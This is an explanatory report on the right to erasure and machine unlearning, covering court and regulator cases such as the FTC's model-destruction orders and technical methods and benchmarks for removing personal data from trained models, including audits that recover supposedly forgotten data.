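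German law allows no further appeal in urgent proceedings, so the decision stands, though it would not bind a court in a full trial. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application by a Dutch foundation because it saw no urgency.

If other courts follow the Cologne court's ruling, fewer people will be able to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful. People could still object under Article 21 of the GDPR.

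### Ireland and Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X, the social network, to the High Court in August 2024 over its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the regulator ended the case. The court therefore never ruled on whether the training was lawful or what should happen to any model weights the posts had already changed.

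In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok, and in February 2026 it opened another into sexualised images that Grok had generated of real people, including children. Both inquiries still appear to be open. The first could become an important precedent, because the Commission can order changes to the processing as well as impose a fine. Since the Rome judgment has pushed the OpenAI cases towards Ireland, the Commission may also decide most of the questions that Italy tried to answer.

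### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models built with data they obtained or used improperly. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy of making a wrongdoer give up unlawful profits. The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook data. The order covered "any algorithms or equations" derived from that data.

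| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos after users closed their accounts | The photos from closed accounts, face data used without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without parental consent | The data and any models or algorithms developed with it |
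| Edmodo, 2023 | An education platform collected children's data without valid consent | Models or algorithms developed with that data |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any data, models or algorithms derived from them |
| Avast, 2024 | A security company sold its users' browsing data | The data it had passed to its subsidiary, and the products and algorithms derived from it |

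The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data. It was enough that the company had used the data to build a model. The FTC did not have to show that the model had memorised anybody's face or that anyone could extract a photo from it. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model trained without the app users' data. Retraining was a realistic way to stay in business for a company with a fairly small model and other training data.

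These cases have limited value as precedents. They were settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC may demand the destruction of a model. None involved a general-purpose language model with millions of users. The United States has no general federal right to erasure, so the orders enforced rules against deception, unfair practices and the collection of children's data.

South Korea's data protection authority has also ordered a company to destroy a model. In January 2025 it found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent the data of about 40 million users to Alipay in China without the users' consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored customers by the risk of a failed payment. The authority fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

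### The EU's power to order erasure

European authorities can also order erasure under Article 58 of the GDPR. In paragraphs 114 to 116 of its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB explained how an authority might respond to a developer that has trained an AI model unlawfully. The authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, depending on the facts and on whether the measure is proportionate.

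When judging proportionality, the authority may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider how the developer could remedy the breach, such as by retraining the model. Under the opinion, cost can therefore influence the choice of penalty, although Article 17(1) does not list it as a reason to refuse an erasure request.

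The GDPR does not cover the operation of a truly anonymous model, so a European authority that wanted to order a model erased would probably first have to find that its weights contain personal data, even if the developer claimed they did not. The FTC did not have to make that finding, so a company in the United States that had trained on improperly obtained data could lose even a model that had memorised nothing.

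### A penalty and a personal request

When an authority orders a developer to destroy a model, it is responding to how the developer treated everyone in the dataset. Suppose a company scrapes ten million people's health forum posts and trains a model on them without a legal basis. If the model is not anonymous, an authority might reasonably decide that the company should not keep it. Destroying the model also takes away what the company gained from the breach, and may deter other companies that expect a fine to cost less than lawful data.

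Suppose the company trained its model lawfully and only Anna Berger objects. She doesn't have to prove misconduct. If her objection succeeds, the company must erase her data, but she can't demand that it destroy a model that has memorised only other people's posts.

If the weights do contain her data, deleting the model would certainly remove it. Article 17 requires deleting the model only if no lesser measure would erase the data. Approximate unlearning matters legally because it might be such a measure. The company could offer to alter the model this way and keep it in service for its other users. She could reply that the alteration had made her address harder to find without erasing it.

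The deletion orders do not help resolve that disagreement. An engineer can confirm that a company has deleted a model file, and can check the records of a replacement model to see which data was used to train it. None of the settlements required a company to keep the old model and prove that one person's data no longer affected it.

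## Unlearning methods with a mathematical guarantee

If a developer deletes Anna Berger's page and trains a new model on everything else, the page has no effect on the new model's weights because it wasn't in the training data. Researchers therefore use full retraining as the standard for judging methods that need less computation. A few of those methods have a proof that their results match retraining, either exactly or within a stated margin. Most methods for large language models have no such proof.

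Retraining does not always produce the same model, even on identical data, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a "match" by comparing probabilities. Suppose one developer repeatedly trains a model without Anna Berger's page, and another repeatedly trains a model with the page and then unlearns it. Unlearning is exact if both procedures have the same probability of producing each possible model. The guarantee applies to the procedure, so nobody can confirm it by looking at one finished model, and it does not establish that the company actually ran the procedure.

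### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way of training that makes exact unlearning cheaper. They call it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". With 20 shards it works like this:

1. The developer divides the training records at random into 20 equal shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. It adds the shard's data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
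3. To answer a query, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote.
4. When a deletion request arrives, it finds the record's shard and slice, deletes the record, returns to the copy saved before that slice, and retrains that one model from there.

The result is exact because the other 19 models never used the record, and the saved copy dates from before the record entered training.

A single request requires retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. Several requests at once usually fall into different shards. If S is the number of shards and K the number of requests, the expected share of the data to retrain on is roughly:

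1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

For 20 shards and 20 requests, this gives 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. On average the requests affect about 13 of the 20 shards, since some shards receive several requests and others none. With 60 requests the share is 95 percent, so retraining only the affected shards saves little over retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the time savings disappeared above about three requests per shard. If the developer instead handled the 20 requests one at a time, it would retrain a twentieth of the data 20 times, which takes about as much computation as one full retraining.

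The formula also assumes that each request concerns one record. If 40 web pages mention Anna Berger, her request alone would affect about 17 shards. Putting all her pages in the same shard would avoid this, but the developer would have to know before training which pages are about her.

Splitting the data also makes the models worse. On a simple set of shopping records, SISA handled eight requests 4.6 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.4 times faster for 39 requests. The share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by about 19 points, because each model had too few examples of each category. A chatbot built this way would consist of 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the text. It would be expensive,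 because all 20 would have to run for every answer, and probably much less capable.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) also qualifies the guarantee, because the proof for SISA assumes that people choose what to delete without reacting to the models they have seen. Real requests are often responses to a model's output, as Max Schrems's was. Such requests may also depend on how the data happened to be split into shards, and the pattern of deletions can then reveal information about deleted records. The paper restores a guarantee by drawing each shard independently of the others.

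### Defining "close enough"

Certified unlearning allows a small difference from retraining, in return for a proved limit on its size. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, set the limit with two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Let T be any set of possible models. Unlearning meets the (ε, δ) standard if, for every such set:

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

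P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in T) + δ

For example, let T be all the models that give "Graz" a probability above 20 percent after "Anna Berger lives in". Suppose that retraining without her page produces such a model 1 percent of the time. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, unlearning must produce one between 0.37 and 2.7 percent of the time. δ is roughly the probability that these limits fail, and experimenters usually set it at 1 in 10,000 or lower.

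Guo and colleagues show that it isn't enough to require the unlearned weights to be close to the retrained ones, though that would be simpler. In some models, one weight is exactly zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If unlearning shrinks that weight to 0.0001, the unlearned and retrained models are almost identical, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the record was there.

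ε is easier to judge as a limit on what an observer can learn. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the developer trained on Anna Berger's page and then unlearned it, or that it never used the page. The observer then examines the unlearned model. If δ is close to zero, the observer's certainty that the developer used the page can rise to at most:

e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

The ceiling depends on what the observer believed beforehand:

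| ε | e^ε | Ceiling if the observer was 1% sure | 50% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% | 96% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% | 99.8% |

With an ε of 0.1, an attacker can learn almost nothing about whether the model was trained on the erased data, while with an ε of 4 the attacker could become nearly certain. These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn far less. But they hold for any attack on the unlearned model, including attacks not yet invented, whereas a failed attempt to extract the data rules out only the attack tried.

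The last column matters for web data. If a developer is known to have trained on a large public crawl that includes Anna Berger's page, an observer may be 90 percent sure, before looking at the model, that the page was in the training data. Certified unlearning limits only how much the model's weights can add to that confidence.

She may also care more about what the page revealed than about whether the developer used it. Suppose the observer knows that the developer used her page but not whether it named Graz or Linz. Each version of the unlearned model must be within a factor of e^ε of the same retrained model, so the two versions can differ from each other by a factor of up to e^(2ε). If the two cities are equally likely at the start and ε is 1, the observer can have up to an 88 percent chance of guessing the right one, instead of 73 percent.

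### Differential privacy

The two inequalities come from differential privacy, an older standard for publishing results from confidential data. Differential privacy requires that training on any two datasets that differ in one record be almost equally likely to produce any given model. This limits every record's influence from the start. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training.

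A model trained this way already meets the certified standard for deleting any one record, so the developer could answer Anna Berger's request without changing the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues do not accept this as unlearning, because each record keeps a small influence on the model. Removing that influence for every record would mean setting ε to zero, and the model would then learn nothing. They make a similar objection to certified removal, whose guarantee is also only probabilistic. The proofs do not establish whether a small ε is legally acceptable.

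Guo and colleagues point out that a system can also allow perfect deletion without being differentially private. For example, a nearest-neighbour program keeps all its training records and classifies a new case by finding the most similar record. It protects nobody's privacy, but the developer can delete a record completely and immediately.

Two practical problems make differential privacy a poor substitute for unlearning. The guarantee weakens as it covers more records, so a model with an ε of 0.1 for one page has an ε of 4 for 40 pages about the same person. The noise also reduces accuracy. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, a fully private network with an ε of about 0.1 correctly read only 22.7 percent of the digits in photographs of house numbers.

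### One certified method, step by step

Guo and colleagues' own method adds less noise and corrects the weights when someone asks for deletion. It is easiest to follow with a model that has a single weight. Suppose the model learns one number, w, that should be as close as possible to the training values 2, 4 and 9. Its error is the sum of the squared distances:

error = (w − 2)² + (w − 4)² + (w − 9)²

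Training finds the lowest point, w = 5, which is the average. There the slopes from the three records cancel out. Someone now asks the developer to delete the 9. At w = 5 that record contributed a slope of 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, so removing it upsets the balance. The curvature of the remaining error, which measures how fast its slope changes, is 2 + 2 = 4. The method, known as a Newton step, divides the slope by the curvature and moves the weight by the result:

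new w = 5 + (−8 ÷ 4) = 3

Retraining on 2 and 4 would also give 3. The step is exact here because the error curve is a parabola. In logistic regression, a common model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, the error curve has a different shape, so the step lands near the lowest point but not on it. The direction in which it misses can reveal something about the deleted record.

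The full method hides that remainder:

1. During the original training, the developer adds a random tilt to the error curve, so that the weights settle at a slightly random point.
2. When a request arrives, it takes the Newton step.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the remainder and adds it to a running total.
4. Once the total exceeds what the random tilt can hide at the chosen ε, it retrains from scratch.

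The proof assumes that the error is convex, meaning that it forms a bowl with one lowest point, and that the records have a limited size, so that no single one can pull the weights arbitrarily far. The developer must also plan for deletion in advance, because the random tilt has to be added before training. Even then, the developer can make only a limited number of deletions before it has to retrain. Unusual records are harder to remove. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped ones had the largest influence on the weights. Deletion requests from people with unusual data would therefore bring on retraining soonest.

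The method works well where its assumptions hold. Guo and colleagues trained a model to classify a million photographs of scenes. Removing a photograph took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. With ε at 1, the model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but preparing it for them lowered its accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent.

But only the last layer of that model was certified. A network trained on a billion Instagram images first turned each photograph into a list of features, which the certified layer then classified. Guo and colleagues treated the Instagram images as public data that nobody would need to remove. Under the GDPR, a public photograph of an identifiable person is still personal data, so an Instagram user could have a ground for erasure from the network, which the proof does not cover.

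The calculation also becomes impossible for a large model. With more than one weight, the curvature is a table with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, the table would have 64 quintillion entries.

### Extending the guarantee to deep networks

Guo and colleagues' proof does not apply to deep neural networks, because their error has many valleys instead of a single bowl. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that does not depend on the shape of the error. The developer first shrinks the weights if they exceed a set size. It then fine-tunes the model on the data it is keeping, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise to every weight at every step. After enough steps, the noise hides nearly all the difference between a model that started with the deleted data and one that did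 not. The developer can then fine-tune normally to restore accuracy without weakening the guarantee.

Strictly, the proof compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, not with an ordinary retrained model. It also doesn't ensure that the model performs well, since replacing all the weights with random numbers would fully meet the guarantee.

The experiments were small. Koloskova and colleagues deleted a tenth of the data from two networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, at an ε of 1. The larger network, which sorted small photographs into ten categories, needed 23 passes through the data to get back to 50 percent accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining from scratch. In an even larger network, they unlearned only the top layers and again treated the rest as public. On a task with 100 categories, their method reached 60 percent accuracy after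 32 passes, only slightly fewer than the 34 needed for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20 percent on the same task, even with an ε of 50.

Noise disrupts larger networks more because every weight receives it. If the noise per weight stays the same, the total disturbance grows with the square root of the number of weights. A model with 8 billion weights would have more than 600 times the disturbance of the network with 20,000. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, tested the method on a small image transformer, the same general type of network as a language model. Accuracy fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent and did not recover after 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

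They also explain why a better proof of the same kind may not help. Koloskova and colleagues' guarantee holds for any starting weights, with the same number of noisy steps. Suppose the method produced a good model from the trained weights in far fewer steps than retraining takes. The guarantee implies that it would also produce an almost equally good model from random weights in the same number of steps. That would be a faster way to train from scratch, so retraining would not have needed so many steps. A method with a guarantee this general therefore can't be both accurate and much faster than retraining.

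Dolgova and Stich rely less on worst-case assumptions. They estimate how far apart the original and retrained weights usually are and add only enough noise to cover that distance, one block of weights at a time. When they removed one of ten categories of photographs, their model reached 83 percent accuracy in under a minute, compared with 86 percent in 46 minutes for retraining.

This is a large improvement, but the proof now depends on an estimate. Dolgova and Stich obtained it from ten pairs of training runs, with and without the deleted data, and a developer would need a new estimate if the kind of deletion changed substantially. Ten pairs of runs are practical for a small image classifier, but not for a language model that a company cannot afford to retrain even once.

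Newton methods have advanced mainly on the kinds of problems they were first used for. The main worked example in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) is still regression with linear models, and *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) covers loss functions with a single minimum. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says similar proofs should work for some networks if deletion leaves the weights in the same valley of the loss surface, but nobody had yet verified this for transformers. *SoK* (2026), a survey, lists several other attempts to certify deep networks, most of which also rely on noisy fine-tuning. None of these works certifies a model on the scale of a commercial chatbot.

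Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, protect the data before training. The developer first trains a base model on an anonymised copy of the data, then fine-tunes it on the original data to improve its quality. When someone asks for deletion, the developer returns to the base model and repeats only the fine-tuning, without that person's records. The person's data can then affect the model only through the anonymised copy. The method works for any type of model, and the experiments covered tables and images.

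Like the Austrian authority, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues accept anonymisation as a form of erasure, but their anonymisation may be too weak. One version of their method shuffles identifying details within groups of at least k people, so that an intruder has at most a 1 in k chance of linking a record to the right person. If k is 10, that chance could be as high as 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's requirement that the likelihood of identification be insignificant. Web text would also be much harder to anonymise than a table, since a name may appear anywhere in a sentence.

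### Comparing the model before and after

Even perfect retraining can reveal information about the person who requested erasure. Suppose, as before, that retraining without Anna Berger's records lowers the probability of "Graz" from 30 to 3 percent. Someone who queried both the old and new models then has good reason to think that the developer deleted data linking her to Graz. They could not have inferred this from the new model alone. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep the old version for comparison.

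Certified unlearning does not prevent this, because it limits only what the new model reveals on its own. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, also using single digits. A program ignores its data and publishes a random digit, say 7. When someone deletes a record containing the digit 5, the program adds 5 to its earlier output and publishes the last digit of the sum, 2. Each output is random on its own, but anyone who has both can recover the 5 by subtraction.

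Researchers have carried out such attacks on real models. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe earlier attacks that compared a model before and after unlearning to detect a deleted record or infer its category. They argue that an attacker rarely has both versions, because a company normally overwrites the old one. In their own experiments, they could often tell which category of images had been removed from the new model alone. Identifying a removed category is easier than detecting one deleted photograph among thousands, but in a face recognition system each category may be a person, so the attack could reveal who had asked to be forgotten.

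A developer can make comparisons harder by processing many deletions together, since an observer then sees only their combined effect. But many unlearning methods need the deleted records to remove their influence, as Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*. A company that saves up requests may therefore keep the records for months after people have asked it to delete them, and a hacker could steal them in the meantime. Guo and colleagues' Newton step has this problem because it calculates the slope from the deleted record. SISA and noisy fine-tuning avoid it because they train only on the remaining data.

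Newatia and colleagues propose saving the sum of the loss gradients for all the training data when training ends. The developer can then delete a record immediately and calculate its contribution later by subtracting the gradients for the remaining data from the saved total. However, the saved total is still partly derived from the deleted record, and there is no proof that the method's result matches retraining.

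### Exposing people who stayed

Deletion can also harm people who never asked for it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the median, the middle value in an ordered list. Suppose five employees earn €31,000, €38,000, €44,000, €52,000 and €60,000, and their company publishes the median, €44,000. The highest earner then has her record deleted, and the company recalculates. With four salaries left, it publishes the lower of the two middle values, €38,000. By following the retraining standard perfectly, the company has revealed another employee's exact salary.

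The median always reveals somebody's exact salary, so it could be considered a bad choice. Cohen and colleagues therefore constructed a task that a program can perform once with differential privacy. The dataset contains real records and some blank ones, and the number of blanks determines which batch of statistical questions about the real records the program answers. A single batch of approximate answers is safe. But an attacker who owns the blank records can delete them one by one, which makes the program answer new batches. Eventually the attacker has enough answers to reconstruct almost all the real records. The attack requires very few blanks compared with the size of the dataset, and it works against any program that reproduces the results of retraining.

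Cohen and colleagues prove that a method can match retraining perfectly, and so satisfy the strictest definition of unlearning, while revealing nearly everything about the people whose data was not deleted. They do not claim that existing unlearning methods leak data in this way, and nobody would train a chatbot to perform the task in their proof.

Cohen and colleagues propose instead that someone who knows the first published result and the deleted records should learn nothing more about the remaining people from later results. A published median fails this requirement, but a published total meets it because anyone who knows the old total and the deleted value can work out the new total by subtraction. The requirement does not protect the person who asks for deletion against comparisons of the old and new results. Cohen and colleagues leave her to weigh that risk before she makes the request.

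## Unlearning and output filters in large language models

No proof of removal works at the scale of a commercial chatbot, so a developer that wants to remove data without retraining the model has to change the weights and then test whether the model seems to have forgotten the data. Most methods need the forget set and a retain set, which is a sample of text the model should still handle well.

### Raising the error on the forget set

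Training lowers a model's error on each sentence. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the opposite by reversing a sign in the training formula:

new weight = old weight + step size × slope of the error on the forget set

Suppose again that the model gives "Graz" a probability of 30 percent after "Anna Berger lives in", and that a model retrained without her page would give it 3 percent. The error on that token starts at 1.2 and should stop rising at about 3.5. But nothing in the formula stops it there, and the error has no upper limit. A few more steps might raise it to 11.5, which corresponds to a probability of one in 100,000. Other text depends on the same weights, so the model soon gets worse at everything else.

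Developers therefore usually add the retain set, and train the model to lower this total:

error on the retain set − error on the forget set

This helps, but the two parts pull the weights in different directions. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models lost much of their general ability while forgetting, then regained it as the forgetting wore off. Another model, trained to keep its predictions on other text unchanged, answered a question about an author's career with a phrase ending in "running running running".

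### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique that developers use to teach chatbots which of two answers people prefer. It treats each passage in the forget set as an answer to avoid. The developer also needs a copy of the original model, because NPO compares the passage's current probability with its original one. If r is the current probability divided by the original, NPO pushes the weights as hard as gradient ascent does, multiplied by:

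2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

The developer chooses β, which controls how far the model may drift. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets it at 0.1. At the start r is 1, so the factor is also 1. With β at 0.1, the factor falls to 0.67 once the passage has become a thousand times less likely, and to 0.18 at ten billion times less likely. NPO damages the model more slowly than gradient ascent because the factor falls, but it falls so gradually that NPO can still ruin the model. A later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the passage instead.

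### Changing internal representations

Each layer of a language model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model to move one chosen layer's representations of text from the forget set towards a fixed random list. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless input for every forgotten fact. Training also keeps the chosen layer's representations of text from the retain set close to their original values.

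The method tends to remove too much. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, taught a small model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people. They tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of these people but keep their subjects. RMU reduced accuracy on those occupations almost to the level of guessing, but accuracy on the subjects also fell, from 99 to 19 percent. This would matter to someone like Max Schrems, who objected to the date of birth ChatGPT gave for him but did not ask for everything about him to be removed.

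Shkabrii and colleagues propose a gentler method, PINT, which kept accuracy on the subjects at 97 percent. It doesn't force the representations to be alike. It only reduces how much they reveal about the next token, using a statistic that is zero when the two are independent. They also prove a limit on what the model can still reproduce:

share of forgotten tokens predicted correctly − share expected from guessing ≤ C × √dependence

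C depends on how complicated the model's predictions are, and it can grow during unlearning, so the developer has to recalculate the limit afterwards. The proof covers only the model's top choice for each next token. Unlike certified unlearning, it does not limit how far the model differs from a retrained one.

### Editing a single fact

Editing methods look for the layers or neurons most closely connected with a fact and change only those. The developer supplies a prompt, such as "Anna Berger lives in", and a new ending, but doesn't need her web page. The method then adjusts the chosen weights until the model completes the prompt with the new ending, while trying to keep its answers to other prompts unchanged.

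An edit can easily be too narrow. For example, Nolte and colleagues edited the American president's surname in a model, but the edit failed when they reworded the question. Maini and colleagues also cite earlier research in which sensitive information remained in the weights after an edit.

If the developer replaces the ending "Graz" with "Linz", the model will output a false statement about a real person, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A neutral ending such as "an undisclosed place" avoids this, but it trains the model to give that answer about her and may leave the old fact in the model.

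### The TOFU benchmark

In January 2024, Maini and colleagues published TOFU ("Task of Fictitious Unlearning"). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The model can't have learned about these authors anywhere else, and fine-tuning a second model without the ones to be forgotten takes little compute, so researchers know what result unlearning should produce.

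TOFU measures forgetting by comparing correct and incorrect answers:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for length. If the wrong answers average 10 percent and the correct one has 40 percent, the ratio is 0.25, and the model still clearly favours the correct answer. A model never trained on text about the author might have a ratio close to 1. A statistical test compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the model trained without data about the authors. The p-value is called the "forget quality". A value below 0.05 means the two models are distinguishable by the usual standard.

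A value above 0.05 shows only that the test found no difference. Forgetting two authors involves just 40 questions, so the test could miss a modest difference.

The other score, "model utility", is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of how well the model answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general. Because it is a harmonic mean, one very low result pulls down the whole score.

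None of the four original methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 when removing two authors. Some reached it with larger forget sets, but only by making the model unusable. In one detailed example, the damage was greatest for the other invented authors, smaller for real authors and slight for general facts.

### The MUSE benchmark

Lee and colleagues used real text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They measured six things:

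| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Give the model the start of a forgotten passage and compare its continuation with the original |
| Knowledge | Ask questions about the forgotten text |
| Privacy leakage | Run a membership inference test and compare the result with a retrained model's |
| Retained ability | Ask questions about related text that should remain |
| Size | Repeat the test with larger forget sets |
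| Repeated requests | Unlearn several forget sets one after another |

Privacy leakage is zero if the test does equally well on the unlearned and retrained models. A large negative score means that the forgotten text still looks like training data. A large positive score means that the model assigns the text an unusually low probability, which also reveals that the text was unlearned. Marino and colleagues call this the "Streisand Effect", after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph drew attention to it.

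These are some of the 2024 results for the news articles:

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
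| NPO with a retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

The retrained model still scores 33.1 on knowledge because it can guess some answers or get a few words right by chance, so a score of zero is a sign of damage. Gradient ascent came closest to the right privacy score, but the resulting model could not answer questions about anything. With a retain set, both methods kept some ability but leaked badly.

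Retained ability also fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and as the researchers processed four requests in a row. A chatbot developer would constantly face the loss from successive requests, since it has at most three months to answer each one and so can't save them up for long.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do considerably better. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, combining each method's scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52, while NPO scored only 0.15. A model not trained on the data to be forgotten scored 0.58. SimNPO came close to that model overall, but on privacy alone it scored 0.63 against the model's 1.00. The ranking also changed considerably when the researchers combined the scores in another way.

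The broadest recent comparison is by Shkabrii and colleagues, who tested seven methods in eight settings and tried about 2,400 configurations. They scored each method on the whole trade-off between forgetting and utility, where 1 means reaching the forgetting target without losing any ability. PINT averaged 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. PINT also worked on a model with 70 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell from 53.0 to 27.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

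In the same comparison, however, every method tested on MUSE's news articles, including PINT, reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as one retrained without them. Removing the wording was easier, since PINT matched the retrained model on verbatim recall and kept 91 percent of the utility. That may be enough for an author who wants a novel removed, but Anna Berger wants a fact removed in any wording.

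*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) added a procedure to several existing methods. In tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, this raised their average forgetting and retention scores on TOFU from about 0.75 to 0.90.

Studies conflict on how much unlearning reduces privacy risk. In *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), most methods that preserved utility hardly reduced it on the TOFU benchmark. The best one lowered two measures of privacy risk by 5.3 and 3.0 percent. *Less is More* (2026) reports that its method reduced the success of membership inference attacks to near chance on two models. Gradient ascent did about as well in that experiment, so a low risk score alone doesn't show that a method is good.

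The privacy tests themselves may also be unreliable. Dorna and colleagues checked 12 measures of forgetting on models whose training data they knew. Membership inference worked well for identifying which models had learned the material to be forgotten, but its result for an unlearned model often changed after compression or a little further training.

### What survives unlearning

Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it needs less memory. This process, called quantisation, can undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), it brought the model's retention of supposedly forgotten knowledge back to about 89 percent. Unlearning methods that preserve utility change each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. If a weight goes from 0.512 to 0.509, for example, both values round to 0.5 at one decimal place.

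Compression doesn't always have this effect. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that it recovered little of the personal information they had tried to remove. Even so, a developer that releases a compressed model can't rely on tests of the full one.

Further training can also test what a model retains after unlearning. When Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forgotten material, many learned it faster than a model that had never seen it. This suggests that some effect of the original training survived unlearning. It doesn't show that an outsider could extract the material, because the researchers supplied it during retraining.

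Hu and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to memorise the years of birth, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They then applied five unlearning methods and acted as an auditor who had full access to the weights and knew the question and the form of the answer, but not the answer.

One model gave only nonsense when asked for a postcode it was meant to forget, so it had a perfect score for forgetting. But when the auditors examined the probabilities it computed, they recovered the postcodes with a score of nearly 97 percent, based on matching characters, in a test that covered only five people. The same kind of audit recovered information of all four types. It recovered nothing beyond chance from a model trained without the records, so the information must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

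NPO resisted the audit better, though a broader search still did better than random guessing. More generally, settings that withstood recovery often seriously damaged the model, while those that kept it useful tended to leave recoverable traces. Hu and colleagues describe their methods as simple, so a determined attacker might recover more.

Some methods leave fainter traces than others. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a simple program on ordinary text to predict the next token from a model's internal representations, then applied it to forgotten text. The program recovered fewer tokens with PINT than with any other method they tested. Nobody appears to have tried the audit by Hu and colleagues on PINT, and the benchmark scores alone can't show whether PINT would pass.

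### Audits of individual records

The average privacy risk can be low while a few people remain exposed, so Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, measured the risk for each record separately. Their test, A-LiRA, is a version of a strong membership inference attack that needs less computation. They applied it to networks that classify small photographs, so the results may not carry over to language models.

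Gu and colleagues trained 500 networks, each on a random half of the photographs, and checked how reliably the test could tell whether a given photograph had been in the training data. They repeated the check after applying three unlearning methods. Most of the removed photographs became harder to detect, but a small share became easier to detect. Someone who asked for erasure could therefore end up more exposed than if they had not asked. Gu and colleagues suggest that similar photographs partly protect one another from detection, and that unlearning may remove the shared features and leave the unusual ones, but they did not test this explanation.

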